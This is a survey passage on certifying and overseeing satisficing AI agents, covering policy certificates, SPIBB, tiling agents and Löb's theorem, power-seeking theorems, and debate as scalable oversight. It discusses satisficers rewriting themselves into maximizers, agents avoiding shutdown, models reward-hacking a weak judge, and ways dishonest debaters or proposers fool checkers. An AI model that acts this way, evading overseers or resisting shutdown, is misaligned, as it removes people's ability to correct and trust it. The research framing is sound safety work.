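Estimating probabilities from experience limits what an agent can certify. Suppose a robot must reach its charging station with probability 1, but each trip through one corridor has a one-in-a-billion chance of trapping it. A million trips would probably not reveal the trap. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves that samples alone can't certify such a requirement in general, even when the agent sees the full state.

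The proof does not rule out certification when we know a minimum probability for every possible transition. If that minimum is 1 percent, the chance that a trap stays hidden for 1,000 trips is only about one in 23,000. The robot can then learn a certificate based on its expected time to reach the target, and a checker can confirm it. But the minimum has to come from a source other than the samples.

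For average reward, agents can do more with data alone. Dann, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Certificates*, studied an agent that learns over many episodes, such as a program that treats one patient after another. Before each episode, the agent announces its policy and two certificates: an interval that contains the policy's expected total reward, and a limit on how far that reward falls below the best possible one. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certificate in every episode is correct, so if δ is 0.05, the chance that any of them is ever wrong is at most 5 percent.

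The agent calculates both certificates from its records of what happened after each action. It gets an upper value by assuming the best wherever it is uncertain and a lower value by assuming the worst. The two values move closer together as the records grow. A satisficer needs only the lower value. If that value is above the threshold, the agent can go ahead, and otherwise a human can take over. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends a similar rule based on the second certificate, deploying a policy only when its possible shortfall is within tolerance.

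Useful certificates can take a long time to arrive. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the number of episodes in which the certified shortfall exceeds ε is at most about

SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε,

times constants and logarithmic factors. For 10 states, 4 actions, 5 steps and an ε of 0.1, this is already 600,000 before those factors. Human intervention can slow things down further. The certificates improve because the agent explores, so if a human takes over whenever they are poor, the agent may never collect the data that would improve them.

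In a simulation, Dann and colleagues changed the mix of cases halfway through four million episodes. The agent's performance dropped, and its certificates immediately showed a larger possible shortfall. The correlation between the certified and the actual shortfall was 0.94. The certificates could track the change because the agent saw the features of each case before announcing them. The theory also assumes that the agent sees the full state. An agent that treated the latest report in the tiger problem as the state would violate this assumption, because what it is likely to hear next also depends on the earlier reports.

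### Improving on a trusted baseline

Sometimes the agent can't experiment, but it has records of how an existing policy performed. A factory might have years of data on pumps that it inspected on a fixed schedule. Safe policy improvement uses such records to find a new policy whose value, with probability at least 1 − δ, is no more than a small allowance ζ below the old policy's value. The old policy's value sets the threshold, so nobody has to choose a target value.

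The simplest method is to estimate a model from the records and find the best policy in that model, but the model may be badly wrong about actions that the records rarely contain. Simão and colleagues build on a method called SPIBB, which changes the old policy only where there is enough data. If an action appears at most N times in a given state, the new policy must take it there with the same probability as the old one. Like a quantilizer, SPIBB relies on behavior that has already proved tolerable, though it maximizes freely where data is plentiful.

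When the agent sees the full state, the allowance is

ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) × √((2/N) × ln(2 × |S| × |A| × 2^|S|/δ)) − (the estimated improvement).

Here V is the largest possible value of a policy, γ is the discount factor, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 10 states, 3 actions, a V of 1, a γ of 0.95, a δ of 0.05 and an N of 100, the first term is about 42. Since every policy's value lies between −1 and 1, the guarantee rules nothing out. Reducing the term to 0.1 would require an N of about 18 million. The formula covers the worst case, and SPIBB does much better in experiments, but anyone who uses SPIBB with an N of 100 is relying on those experiments, not on the certificate.

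Simão and colleagues extend SPIBB to POMDPs by treating each combination of a memory node and an observation as a state. Their guarantee requires that, for some fixed k, the agent can learn as much from its last k observations as from its whole history. The tiger problem violates this for every k, because the agent can always become more certain by listening longer. The guarantee also covers only the reward in the records, which may be a poor proxy for the intended goal.

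The experiments used a maze, the tiger problem and a voicemail machine that must infer whether a user wants to keep a message. Each problem had 500 datasets at each of several sizes, from one episode to 10,000. Ordinary learning, without SPIBB's restriction, often did worse than the old policy when there was little data. SPIBB was much more reliable, and it outperformed ordinary learning at every dataset size on the tiger and voicemail problems when the old policy remembered two observations.

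SPIBB failed on the voicemail problem when both the old and the new policy used only the latest observation. The new policy was worse than the old one even with plenty of data, and raising N wasn't enough to fix this. The old policy chose partly at random, which made up for some of its missing memory, but SPIBB replaced it with a policy that always took the same action after the same observation. Letting the new policy remember one more observation solved the problem. SPIBB could not have detected the failure from its counts, because each observation had appeared often enough to count as familiar.

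## Will an agent that settles keep settling when it can change itself?

A certificate covers one policy, but an agent that can rewrite its own program can replace that policy with one that might not settle. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* calls an agent reflectively stable if the way it thinks is also the way it wants to think. An agent usually can't predict exactly what a better version of itself will do. A chess player who decides to think for another minute expects to spend it trying to win, but doesn't know which move will result. Because the agent can't check every future action in advance, it needs a general reason to trust its successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper on this problem by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares.

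### An agent that acts only on proof

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) treats this question as a problem in logic. It calls an agent "tiling" if the agent approves successors very similar to itself, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The agent in the paper takes an action only if it can prove that the action achieves its goal. It is a kind of satisficer, since any action with such a proof is acceptable.

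Suppose a program controls the valves in a chemical plant and has to keep the pressure below a limit. Leaving the valves alone is safe. The program changes a valve only if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms and rules called T, that the change is safe. An engineer then offers it a faster successor with exactly the same rule. Installing the successor is also an action, so the program needs a proof that this is safe. The obvious argument is:

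1. The successor changes a valve only after proving in T that the change is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So every change the successor makes is safe.

The program can confirm the first step by reading the successor's code, but it can't prove the second step in T. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, states that if T proves "if T proves X, then X is true," then T already proves X. It holds for any T with a definite list of axioms that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. A short proof goes as follows:

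1. Suppose T proves "if T proves X, then X is true." Add "X is false" to T as an extra axiom. The enlarged system can now prove that T does not prove X.
2. If T does not prove X, then adding "X is false" cannot cause a contradiction. So the enlarged system has proved its own consistency.
3. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.
4. So adding "X is false" to T does cause a contradiction, which means that T proves X.

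Let X be "opening valve 7 halfway is safe." T can prove "if the successor proves X, then X is true" only if T also proves X. The program would therefore need its own proof for every change the successor might make, and there would be little point in having a successor. If T proved that all its proofs were correct, including any proof that 0 = 1, then T would prove that 0 = 1. An inconsistent system proves everything, so the program could prove that any valve change was safe, including one that would blow up the plant.

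The obstacle arises even if T is perfectly reliable and the successor is an exact copy. It also affects a program that never rewrites itself but must rely on what it will do tomorrow. Demski and Garrabrant point out that, from an agent's point of view, its future self is just another part of the environment.

### Ways around the obstacle

*Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) describes two partial solutions, one of which is descending trust. The agent starts with a system T100, which includes the assumption that whatever T99 proves is true. T99 includes the same assumption about T98, and so on. No system includes this assumption about itself, so Löb's theorem causes no trouble, but each successor has to reason in a weaker system than the last. A program that rewrote itself every week would run out of systems in less than two years.

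The other solution, model polymorphism, replaces the number with an unspecified level κ. The system at level κ + 1 trusts the system at level κ, and proofs must hold for every value of κ. Every generation can then use the same written rule.

This requires strong mathematical assumptions. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built a principle of the form "if X is provable, then X" into HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs. They had to assume that a large cardinal exists, meaning an infinity so big that standard set theory can't prove there is one. With that assumption, HOL4 can construct a model of its own logic in which everything the logic proves is true. This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because the principle covers only proofs that don't use the large-cardinal assumption. Model polymorphism needs an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals,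 even when it is only used to replace a valve controller.

The forum post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* proposes a simpler rule. An agent X accepts a successor Y if Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X can accept a copy of itself immediately, since X can't lose in fewer steps than X. It doesn't have to prove that it will never lose.

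The designers can prove that instead, provided they trust Peano arithmetic. X can't lose in one step, because they built it that way. So no successor that X accepts can lose in one step, which means X can't lose in two steps. The same argument covers three steps, four steps and so on. The post leaves open how far the rule can be generalized.

That rule suits goals about avoiding something. Goals about getting something done have a further problem, which Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox. Suppose the program has to replace a worn valve at some point and trusts its future self to do it. Leaving the job until tomorrow is then good enough today, and the same reasoning will apply tomorrow. Every decision passes the check, but the valve never gets replaced. A deadline would fix this case, because putting the job off on the last day would fail the check.

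The Löbian obstacle may matter only to agents that insist on proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches conditions under which such agents keep their properties over time. But these results are for agents that maximize expected utility, while the earlier proof-based results were for limited decision rules such as satisficing with a threshold. A designer who wants a probabilistic agent to keep settling can't simply apply either set of results.

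### A suggester and a verifier

A requirement for proof doesn't determine where the proofs come from. Fallenstein and Soares discuss a design called suggester-verifier, which Kumar and Fallenstein tried to build. It divides the agent into two programs, which work as follows:

1. The suggester looks at the latest observation and proposes a command, with a proof that the command is no worse than a default. This program can be complicated, and nobody has to trust it.
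2. The verifier, a simple program that people can trust, checks the proof.
3. If the proof is correct, the agent carries out the command. Otherwise it carries out the default.

Kumar and Fallenstein worked in Botworld, a simulated world where robots can build, inspect, reprogram and destroy other robots. They wanted an agent that could rewrite itself into a provably safe agent with the same two-part design. "Safe" could mean that a particular robot is never destroyed.

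The agent is guaranteed never to carry out a command that is worse than the default, however bad or devious the suggester is. As with the CPLUS planner, the designers have to trust only the model, the checker and the stated requirement, but these can be hard to get right. In Botworld, the suggester's proof contains a copy of the rules of the whole world. Nobody has a complete set of rules for a chemical plant, so a proof there would be about a simplified model.

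The requirement may be a proxy, like the boat's score. The guarantee also covers only the command. In the simple version above, if the suggester never finished, the agent would not reach even its default.

The design also does not make an agent settle. A suggester could look for the highest-scoring command that has a proof, and the agent would then be a maximizer restricted to provable actions. Kumar and Fallenstein also mention that the agent could raise its minimum utility requirement. If it did this at every rewrite, fewer actions would count as good enough each time, and the threshold would approach the highest level the agent could prove.

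By 2017, they had a partial proof that their program was correct. They estimated that a self-improving Botworld agent would take about four person-years to build, in addition to the more than 25 that had already gone into the tools it needed. They also thought it was too early for proofs about AI systems in general, because it was still unclear what such proofs should show.

Amin (2026) argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that self-modification with proofs is becoming practical, partly because language models can now propose both a change and its proof. Amin demonstrates this on an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The interpreter can change its own rules while it runs, but only if the proof checker Lean confirms a proof that everything that worked before still gives the same result.

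One change that passes lets a number act as multiplication, so (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The system rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because there is no proof that it keeps the old results. The check works well because "keep the old results" is an exact requirement, but passing it doesn't show that anyone wanted the new behavior. A change that made (2 3 4) add the numbers would presumably pass too. The rules for accepting changes can also change, but only with approval from a checker one level up. Amin lists the proof theory of such repeated self-reference among the open questions.

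### Can a satisficer turn into a maximizer?

The agents that require proof try to keep their rule but have trouble justifying it, whereas an ordinary satisficer may have no reason to keep its rule. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong 2011) considers an agent that is satisfied once its expected utility reaches a threshold. If the threshold is nine paperclips, for example, the agent is satisfied when it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten.

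A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. So, other things being equal,

expected utility with a maximizer in charge ≥ expected utility with a satisficer in charge.

If a satisficer can reach its threshold by following some plan, it can also reach it by turning itself into a maximizer and letting the maximizer act. When the plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple, the rewrite is the easier way to succeed. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless someone programs in very good rules against this. The main exception is a world where others punish maximizers.

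A commenter on the post gives a case where the rewrite is necessary. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine or turn them down and get ten. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect

(8 + 9)/2 = 8.5,

which is below her target. As a maximizer, she would hold out for ten and could expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. So she rewrites herself.

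However, Sally only has to commit to turning down the first prize, not become a maximizer in general. Other commenters argue that a satisficer that chose a whole strategy at the start wouldn't need to rewrite itself. It would also stay closer to the original design, because it would still break ties in its usual way whenever several strategies met the target. The example also depends on a demanding target, since Sally could stay as she is if the target were 8.5.

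The usual reply to Armstrong is that when staying a satisficer is good enough, the agent is indifferent between staying one and rewriting itself as a maximizer, because both options meet the threshold. Armstrong answers that becoming a maximizer is enough by itself to meet the threshold, whereas staying a satisficer may not be, since the agent still has to do something. Armstrong also denies that a satisficer cares whether it will keep meeting its threshold. An agent that had to keep its expected utility above the threshold forever could blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold, since it would then never receive bad news.

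The reply is right that a satisficer doesn't want to become a maximizer, but indifference does little to prevent it from becoming one. If the agent picks at random among acceptable plans, and one in a hundred of them includes rewriting itself as a maximizer, the chance that it has become one is about 63 percent after 100 decisions and over 99 percent after 500. The change is also likely to be permanent because, by Armstrong's inequality, a maximizer would usually expect to lose utility by turning back into a satisficer.

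A satisficer can also create a maximizer without changing its own code. Another commenter points out that building a maximizing helper to gather resources is often a simple way to meet a threshold, and that the helper may keep gathering them after the threshold is met. A ban on rewriting would therefore have to cover everything the agent builds.

Quantilizers have a similar weakness. Demski and Garrabrant note that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own rule when it improves itself or builds other agents. The 1/q bound limits the chance of this in a single decision. If people would build an unrestrained maximizer one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer would do so at most one time in 10,000. Over a thousand decisions, though, the chance of it happening at least once could reach almost 10 percent. One in a million may also be too low if the trusted distribution comes from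 software engineers, who routinely write programs that maximize things.

### Most goals favor staying switched on

An agent could keep its rule and still try to avoid being switched off. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove that many decision rules, including forms of satisficing and quantilizing, have this tendency for most goals. They use "power" to mean roughly the ability to reach many different outcomes. A decision rule is retargetable if changing its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

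In their example from the game Pac-Man, going left leads to death by a ghost, and going right leads to a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, in any of the six possible orders. A maximizer survives in four of the six. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 chooses at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5. It always survives in the two orders where death is worth 0, and survives half the time in the other four.

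So both agents survive two-thirds of the time on average. The average is the same for any rule that considers only the utilities, whether or not it settles, because such a rule must choose each outcome equally often across all six orders, and two of the three outcomes require survival.

The general theorem compares a small set of outcomes, such as those that follow a shutdown, with a larger set that contains n copies of it. Shuffling any goal's utilities among the outcomes in every possible way produces a collection of goals. Excluding ties, the goals that make the agent favor the larger set outnumber those that make it favor the smaller set by at least n to one.

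The proof is a counting argument. Swapping the utility of shutdown with that of each of the n alternatives turns each goal that favors shutdown into n goals that favor staying on. No two of these swaps produce the same goal. The result also covers best-of-N, and even an agent that tries to get the *lowest* utility.

For satisficers and quantilizers, the theorem makes the following assumptions:

- There are finitely many options, and the larger set contains exact copies of the smaller one. Swapping those copies must leave the full set of options unchanged.
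- Every shuffled version of a goal counts equally, however unlikely a designer would be to choose it.
- The satisficer chooses uniformly at random among all options above its threshold.
- The quantilizer's trusted distribution gives every option the same probability.

More generally, Turner and Tadepalli show that the result holds for any choice that depends only on the options' expected utilities. They don't yet see how to apply the theorem to POMDPs with infinitely many states.

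A limit on effort can break the assumption that only utilities matter, because the choice then also depends on how hard an option is to reach. A trusted distribution based on human behavior breaks the assumption of equal probabilities. As Turner and Tadepalli note in another context, turning a steering wheel at random differs from driving to a random destination.

To see how much these changes matter, suppose an agent can accept shutdown or stay on and bring about any of 500 other outcomes, all with different utilities. The table shows the chance that it accepts shutdown, averaged over every way of shuffling the utilities among the outcomes. The "trusting" quantilizer uses a distribution that gives shutdown a 50 percent probability and each other outcome 0.1 percent.

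| Agent | Average chance of accepting shutdown |
|---|---|
| Maximizer | 0.2% |
| Satisficer that picks at random among acceptable outcomes | 0.2% |
| Quantilizer with equal probabilities | 0.2% |
| Satisficer that considers shutdown first, half of outcomes acceptable | 50% |
| Satisficer that considers shutdown first, 1% of outcomes acceptable | 1% |
| Trusting quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 50% |
| Trusting quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10% |
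| Trusting quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1.1% |

A satisficer that starts with the option requiring the least effort accepts shutdown whenever shutdown meets its threshold. This helps a lot with an easy threshold but very little with a demanding one. The trusting quantilizer likewise loses its advantage as q shrinks. Both advantages also depend on the agent having a goal that shutdown can satisfy, and people rarely give machines such goals.

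Limited ability can have the same effect as a limit on effort. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. An early learning algorithm, DQN, never found its way out of the first room, so no choice of reward could have made it seek the larger set of outcomes outside. A choice of reward probably could do this with Go-Explore, which is much better at exploring. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, so safety that depends on an agent's incompetence would not last.

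The theorem does not fully apply to an agent that acts only on proof, because the agent's choice depends on which proofs it can find as well as on utilities. If it accepts shutdown by default and rarely finds a proof that anything else is good enough, it will accept shutdown under nearly every goal, but it will also get very little done.

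## Is checking an action easier than finding one?

Proofs are hard to find, but a simple program can check one once it is written. The suggester-verifier design relies on this verification-generation gap, the difference in difficulty between checking a solution and producing one. Where the gap is wide, a weak but trustworthy checker could supervise a much more capable agent.

### A tour of twenty towns

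The standard example is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. If someone proposes such a route through 20 towns, we can check it in a few minutes with a map by confirming that each town appears once and that a road joins each town to the next. Finding a route by trying every order of the towns could require checking 19!/2 orders, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. Better methods exist, but the time every known method needs on the hardest maps grows exponentially with the number of towns.

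This problem is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and nobody has proved that any problem in NP must be slow to solve. If P = NP, all of them can be solved in polynomial time, and much of the gap between checking and finding could disappear. Most computer scientists expect that P ≠ NP.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, produced a gap between checking and finding in a single small language model. They trained it on pairs of routes, one valid and one not, and scored each route by how much the training had raised its probability. On new pairs, the valid route scored higher 99.3 percent of the time, yet the model never wrote a valid route itself. This is possible because the score depends only on the change in probability. If training makes valid routes a hundred times as likely, the model can recognize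 them, but a route that started with a one in a trillion chance of being written still has only a one in ten billion chance.

### Any checker can search

A checker can always find solutions by trial and error. It draws candidates at random and stops at the first one it accepts. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, give the expected number of tries:

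expected tries = (number of possible answers) / (number of correct answers).

If one answer in ten is correct, guessing at random and checking each guess takes ten tries on average. If only one round trip through the 20 towns works, it takes about 6 × 10¹⁶. So how much harder it is to find an answer than to check one depends on how common correct answers are.

The formula assumes a checker that never makes mistakes. Suppose instead that it accepts every good candidate and also 1 percent of the bad ones. If one candidate in 100 is good, about half of the accepted candidates are bad. If one in 10,000 is good, about 99 percent of the accepted candidates are bad, because the same checker has to test many more bad candidates for each good one. So when finding a good action is much harder than checking one, a checker is more useful but also needs to be more accurate.

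### When producing is the easy part

Two graphs have the same structure if we can turn one into the other by renaming its points. We can easily produce two graphs that differ, for example by drawing one with three edges and one with four. But Chandak and colleagues point out that confirming that an arbitrary pair differs can be hard. Two graphs with 20 points each might have the same simple counts, such as the number of edges, and there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to match up their points.

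Finding an answer gets easier when many answers are correct, but judging a borderline one may not. Anyone can name a load that an old bridge will hold, such as one bicycle, but it takes an engineer to decide whether the bridge will hold a 38-tonne truck. Even with many correct answers, checking is easy if the boundary between right and wrong is easy to see. There are infinitely many odd numbers, for example, and we can recognize one from its last digit.

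*The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (Peyrichou, 2026) makes a similar point about formal grammars. Producing some grammatical sentence is trivial, but producing one that meets tight constraints can be at least as hard as analyzing a sentence. The producer may be free to choose an easy sentence, whereas the checker has to handle whichever one it is given.

An agent that only needs to pass the check therefore has an advantage unrelated to search. It can propose an action that is easy to check, such as the bicycle, or make checking easier by supplying a certificate, such as "these graphs have three and four edges." A maximizer that earns more for heavier loads will keep proposing trucks close to the weight limit, where the checker is most likely to be wrong.

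### Language models as solvers and checkers

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, compared solving and checking on the same mathematics problems. They collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, leading models at the time, to recent olympiad-level problems. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading the solutions' 1,860 steps, and counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. They marked 58 percent of the steps correct.

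Each model then graded its own solutions. On all but a few problems, it graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had solved correctly. This is encouraging, but a model could make the two shares equal just by approving every step, because it would then grade correctly exactly the steps it had solved correctly. To do better than that, it only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones.

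Many of the 29 models tested as checkers approved nearly every step. Judging by the published scores, GPT-4.1 accepted about 98 percent of the correct steps but caught only about 14 percent of the wrong ones. GPT-5, the best checker, averaged 86.5 percent across correct and wrong steps. Models that were better at solving hard problems generally ranked higher as checkers, which suggests to Pandit and colleagues that a checker needs some of that ability. Mistakes by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three solvers, were the easiest to catch, so a fixed checker may miss more errors as the agent it supervises improves.

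On two standard tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge, Chandak and colleagues found that models checked answers about as well as they answered questions without seeing the options, and smaller models checked worse. To measure checking, they showed a model each option of a multiple-choice question separately and asked whether it was the answer. The model got credit only if it accepted the right option and rejected all the others. This is demanding, since a model that judges each of ten options correctly 95 percent of the time, independently, gets all ten right only 60 percent of the time. But the standard suits an agent that searches through many candidates, because accepting one wrong candidate ends the search.

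For facts, the gap between recognition and recall depends on training. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on sentences stating them. The models learned to recognize a fact before they could recall it, and more training usually closed the gap. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly.

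They found a similar gap when they asked GPT 5.4 about basketball games from around 2013. It recalled the final score half the time, but when given a score to check, it accepted the correct one 80 percent of the time and rejected a wrong one 88 percent. These figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, because guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right and almost no exact scores. Even so, its average of 84 percent on the yes-or-no questions is well above chance.

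The most worrying result came from changing a fact. After training on the new version, the models gave the new answer when asked, but they accepted both the new and old answers as true. The training sentences didn't state that the old answer was now false. An agent that checked its plans against such a memory could approve a plan that relied on a repealed law.

### A better average is not a guarantee

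A story has no correct answer to check against. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, therefore define the gap as a gain in expected quality. A model writes several stories and picks the one it thinks best, and the gap is how much better that story is, on average, than a single attempt. With two stories,

gain = (average difference in quality) × (the judge's skill above chance),

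where the skill gives more weight to pairs that differ more. Suppose two stories differ by 0.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model picks the better one 70 percent of the time regardless of the difference. The gain is then 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5), or 0.04. It falls to zero if all the stories are equally good or the judge is guessing, and it turns negative if the judge tends to prefer the worse story.

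In their tests, a model's own pick beat a single attempt even with two stories to choose from, and the advantage grew with the number of stories. They then trained a model on its own comparisons, adding one criterion at a time. Professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 70.5 percent of cases. But when they trained on a fixed list of criteria, the training score kept rising while the stories didn't consistently improve.

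This is a much weaker result than a checked proof. In the example with two stories, the model still picks the worse one three times in ten, and if both are terrible, it picks a terrible story every time. An agent that chose its actions this way would do better on average, but there would be no limit on how bad any one action could be.

### An action has no answer key

Checking is easiest when the checker already has the answer. Chandak and colleagues gave a model with 1.7 billion parameters the reference answers to a set of mathematics questions. Its grades' agreement with the true grades was 0.97, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A model with 671 billion parameters but no reference answers scored 0.72. A checker can't get this help with an action no one has tried, because there is no reference answer for it.

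Everything that makes a proof valid is on the page, but a plan to reline a town's water pipes doesn't contain everything needed to judge it. A checker can quickly confirm that the costs add up and that the plan covers every street, but can't tell from the plan whether the lining will release chemicals in twenty years. Similarly, the policy checks for POMDPs are quick because they take a model of the world as given.

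It can also be hard to tell from a finished product how the agent made it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that carries out a social science project. The agent should not calculate statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then report the most surprising one, but people may not have thought to tell it that. Every number in the resulting paper could be correct, so checking the numbers might not reveal how the agent chose which one to report.

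Trial and error is also more harmful with actions than with proofs, because an agent like SELECT suffers the consequences of every bad action it tests, while a mathematician can discard a thousand failed proofs without harming anyone else.

### Questions can replace strength

A checker that can't judge a claim alone may be able to test whoever makes it. This is the idea behind interactive proofs, in which a checker with limited computing power questions a powerful prover that may be lying. A well-known protocol from the 1980s handles the two graphs that are hard to tell apart:

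1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs.
2. It shuffles the names of that graph's points and shows the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph it came from.

If the graphs differ in structure, a powerful enough prover always answers correctly. If they have the same structure, the shuffled graph could have come from either, so the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million. As long as the prover can't see the coin, twenty correct answers therefore leave the checker almost certain that the graphs differ, which it could not have worked out alone.

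In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed for AI safety in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the main theoretical result, which is that a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE if both sides play optimally. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP and probably much more.

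To check the claim that White can force a win in a board game, a judge working alone might have to consider every reply to every move. In a debate, the system that makes the claim plays White and its opponent plays Black, so the judge only has to look at the final position. If both play perfectly, White wins exactly when the claim is true. The judge may not even need to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies the minimum number of bits a judge has to inspect and finds that it is very small.

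### Arguments that nobody can refute

Optimal play is a strong assumption. The researcher Beth Barnes pointed out in 2020 that a dishonest debater might build a long argument with a flaw that its equally capable opponent can't find. If one step in a thousand is false and the opponent can only challenge one step at random, the opponent will miss the false step 99.9 percent of the time. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

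Li and colleagues propose a debate protocol that penalizes fragile arguments. One debater, Alice, divides her claim into sub-claims and states which ones are true. If the other debater, Bob, shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, she loses. Otherwise, he picks one sub-claim, and the debate moves on to that. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the remaining sub-claim.

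In a version of their example, a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66, and Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error by checking one at random. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could change the outcome, so Bob can object that the argument is too fragile.

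With three rounds like this, Bob catches a false claim at least one time in 64. Repeating the debate about 290 times raises his chance of catching it to 99 percent. The human then judges about 290 sub-claims instead of the 99³, or 970,299, that checking everything would require.

The method saves no work on a proof that a single false step would ruin. It suits conclusions that would survive a few mistakes. For actions, this favors plans that still work if one or two of their assumptions are false.

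The theory also assumes that the human's judgments are correct. Suppose people wrongly reject 1 percent of true sub-claims, and one rejection is enough for Alice to lose. Over 290 repetitions, an honest Alice would have about a 95 percent chance of losing. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can use substantially fewer judgments without information about how people make them, so further progress will probably require studying how people judge.

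### Debates in front of real judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI system argued for one answer and participants could question it, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Debate seems to have helped, but 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Groups that combined their answers by weighted voting reached 65.3 percent.

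Debate had mixed results with AI judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for mixed results like these. In the study, one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another criticized it, and a weaker model judged it. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. Neither was true in the other two. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule. Where the critic helped, it particularly reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved,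 which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a long debate may be unnecessary.

A critic may matter more when a model trains against the judge and can learn its weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using only the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as its reward. The model learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. When training included a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed high for much longer. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 percent.

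The critic could also exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues had to cap critiques at 150 words. An adversarial format may not be best for very weak judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that the weakest judges did 6.3 percent better on average when two AI systems worked through their disagreements together, while stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

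All of these experiments used questions whose answers the researchers already knew, because otherwise they couldn't have scored the judges. In a debate over the water pipes, a critic could show the judge worrying results from a laboratory test of the lining. If nobody has run such a test, neither debater has any results to show the judge.

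## What happens when the checker sees less than the agent?

A checker that lacks a relevant fact will sometimes accept a bad action, and even a low error rate can mean that many of the actions it accepts are bad. The checker described earlier accepts every good proposal and 1 percent of the bad ones. When 1 percent of proposals are good, about half of the actions it accepts are bad.

Let p be the share of proposals that are good and f the share of bad proposals that pass. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the general formula:

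share of accepted actions that are bad = (1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f).

With the same checker, the share rises to about 91 percent when p is 0.1 percent, so a check is worth less on harder tasks. To keep the share below one in ten at that p, the checker could pass at most about one in every 9,000 bad proposals.

### Trying again until something passes

Retrying doesn't change this share, because each new proposal comes from the same mix of good and bad. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), the chance of ending up with a good action is the product of two factors:

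chance of a good result = (chance that something passes) × (share of accepted actions that are good).

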